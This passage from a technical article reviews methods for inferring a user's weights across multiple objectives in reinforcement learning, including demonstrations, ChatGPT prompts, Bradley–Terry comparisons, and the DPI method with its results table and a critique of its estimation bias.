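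The similarity scores look less impressive when compared with those of equal weights, which require no evidence. The experts' sample answers for ChatGPT include weights such as 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. Equal weights have a cosine similarity of 0.707 with these, the same as the score for a demonstration, and between 0.66 and 0.77 across all the sample answers. If the experts' weights for the test scenarios were similar, a demonstration was no better than equal weights, and ChatGPT was worse.

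Comparisons of single episodes also produced suspiciously extreme weights. The Gini index of these weights, a measure of concentration, was 0.8 with 20, 50 or 500 comparisons. With five objectives, the ordinary Gini index reaches 0.8 only if one objective has all the weight. The scale of the returns may be the cause. When x = ω·(**v**₁ − **v**₂) is small, the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability is approximately −0.69 + x/2, which is linear in the weights. A linear function on the simplex is highest at a corner, so the best-fitting weights put everything on one objective even if the user's weights are mixed. Estimating how consistently the user chooses, as with β above, would avoid fixing this scale in advance.

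### Instructions and language models

ChatGPT's instructions-to-weights method had the second-highest win rate, even though its weights were relatively far from the experts'. Inaccurate weights can still produce the right behaviour if they fall within the range where that behaviour is optimal. Performance also depended on the prompt. Similarity was 0.530 with a plain prompt and 0.614 with step-by-step reasoning, but it fell to 0.482 when Hwang and colleagues added six worked examples to the step-by-step prompt. These results are from 2023, so current models may do better.

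Even a better language model would need the size of each objective's rewards, which the prompt leaves out, describing the objectives only in words. In the robot's environment, the robot loses 0.01 points for time at each step, while seeing every object in the house earns 4 points for object exploration. As in the earlier examples, equal weights need not mean equal influence. One solution is to rescale the objectives before asking for weights, or to ask about concrete trade-offs, such as how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a collision.

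The Bradley–Terry model can also personalise a language model's answers. Suppose one reward model scores each answer for detail and another for brevity. A user's choices between pairs of answers can then show how much weight the user gives to detail and to brevity, so that user doesn't need a new reward model. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) suggest in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* treating disagreements between people who rate a language model's answers as differences in how they weight the objectives.

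The number of choices needed to estimate a user's weights depends heavily on how the paired answers differ. Suppose one answer scores 1 point higher for detail and 1 point lower for brevity than the other, and the user weights both equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a known scale, n such choices estimate the weight with a standard error of about 1/√n, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 choices. If the answers differ by 3 points on each objective instead, 11 choices are enough. Learning a user's weights from a few choices therefore requires pairs with large, contrasting differences.

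### When the objectives are unknown too

In their experiments, Mu and colleagues instead use comparisons to learn the reward for each objective. They give a teacher two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and ask which stretch is better under those weights. Because the weights are part of the question, the answers can't reveal a user's hidden weights. But once the agent has learned the rewards, it could infer those hidden weights from comparisons made without stated weights.

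On Deep Sea Treasure and the fruit tree, a policy trained on the learned rewards with envelope Q-learning had an average utility close to that of a policy trained on the true rewards. On energy storage and motorway driving tasks, its average utility was higher. The teacher was a program that knew the true rewards and answered 3,000 questions in each round of feedback. Few people could answer that many, or judge reliably which behaviour would be better if, say, protein had a weight of 0.3 and water 0.1.

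*LEMUR* (2026) learns both the objectives and the policies from several teachers with conflicting preferences, without predefined rewards. It outperformed recent preference-based methods on control and robotics tasks. Most of its tests also used programs as teachers, but a small experiment with people showed that the approach is feasible. Methods like these could help when a user cares about something outside the original objectives, such as politeness on the restaurant hotline.

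### Inferring weights from context

Priorities can change during a task. A robot with plenty of time may take the safest route, then accept more risk as a deadline approaches. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), which updates the weights from recent events without asking anyone.

A network reads the last few states and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a vector z, with one entry per objective. The softmax function turns z into positive weights ω that sum to one. Training pushes this distribution towards

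p(z | e) ∝ p₀(z) exp(β ω·**G**(e)),

where e is the recent history, p₀ is a standard Gaussian, **G**(e) is the estimated vector return and β is a constant, set to 1. Two further training terms encourage the weights to point in the same direction as the return and to match the weights the agent selects when it acts. To select them, the agent draws eight candidates ω⁽ⁱ⁾ at each step and chooses the one with the highest ω⁽ⁱ⁾·**V**(s, ω⁽ⁱ⁾), its predicted utility under its own weights.

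Cao and colleagues tested DPI in two main environments that change suddenly. In Queue, an agent waiting for food can stay in line or push ahead. In Maze, it must reach a goal despite new hazards, shorter deadlines and higher energy use.

| Method | Success, Queue | Success, Maze | Average return, Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope method with weights set by rules | 25.1% | 0.01% | 10.4 |
| DPI | 40.0% | 59.0% | 30.2 |
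| Single-objective PPO, trained on success | 46.9% | 61.1% | −15.3 |
| Single-objective PPO, trained on the evaluation reward | 1.0% | 0.05% | 85.6 |
| Hand-written weight updates with access to event signals | 49.3% | 62.9% | 40.3 |

DPI did much better than the envelope method with rule-based weights. Each PPO agent beat DPI on the measure it was trained for but did far worse on the other. In a half-cheetah task with similar changes, DPI succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 53% for the rule-based envelope method and almost 100% for the hand-written updates. DPI can therefore adapt well without being told when conditions change.

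But DPI's formula uses the agent's own returns, not scores or choices from a user, so it doesn't estimate an outside scorer's hidden weights. It favours weights that give the agent's returns a high score. Suppose the agent plays A in the three-policy example and gets (10, 0). With β = 1, the distribution over z peaks at weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The peak would be the same whether the user's weight on the first objective was 0.9 or 0.2.

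The choice between candidates has the same bias. The best policy at w = 0.5 is B, with a utility of 6.5, and the best at w = 0.9 is A, with a utility of 9. DPI would choose 0.9 over 0.5, although a user with a weight of 0.5 would give A only 5 points. DPI scores each candidate under that candidate's own weights, whereas the envelope update scores every candidate under the same fixed weights, so the two steps differ, although Cao and colleagues describe DPI's as "exactly the envelope operator".

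To infer a user's weights, the formula would have to measure how well ω explains the user's response. If the user gives an episode with return **v** a score u, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, the appropriate factor is exp(−(u − ω·**v**)²/(2s²)). Maximising the product of these factors over several episodes gives the least-squares regression described earlier. The starting estimate could still come from context, for example with more weight on speed when a deadline is close, and the user's scores would correct it.
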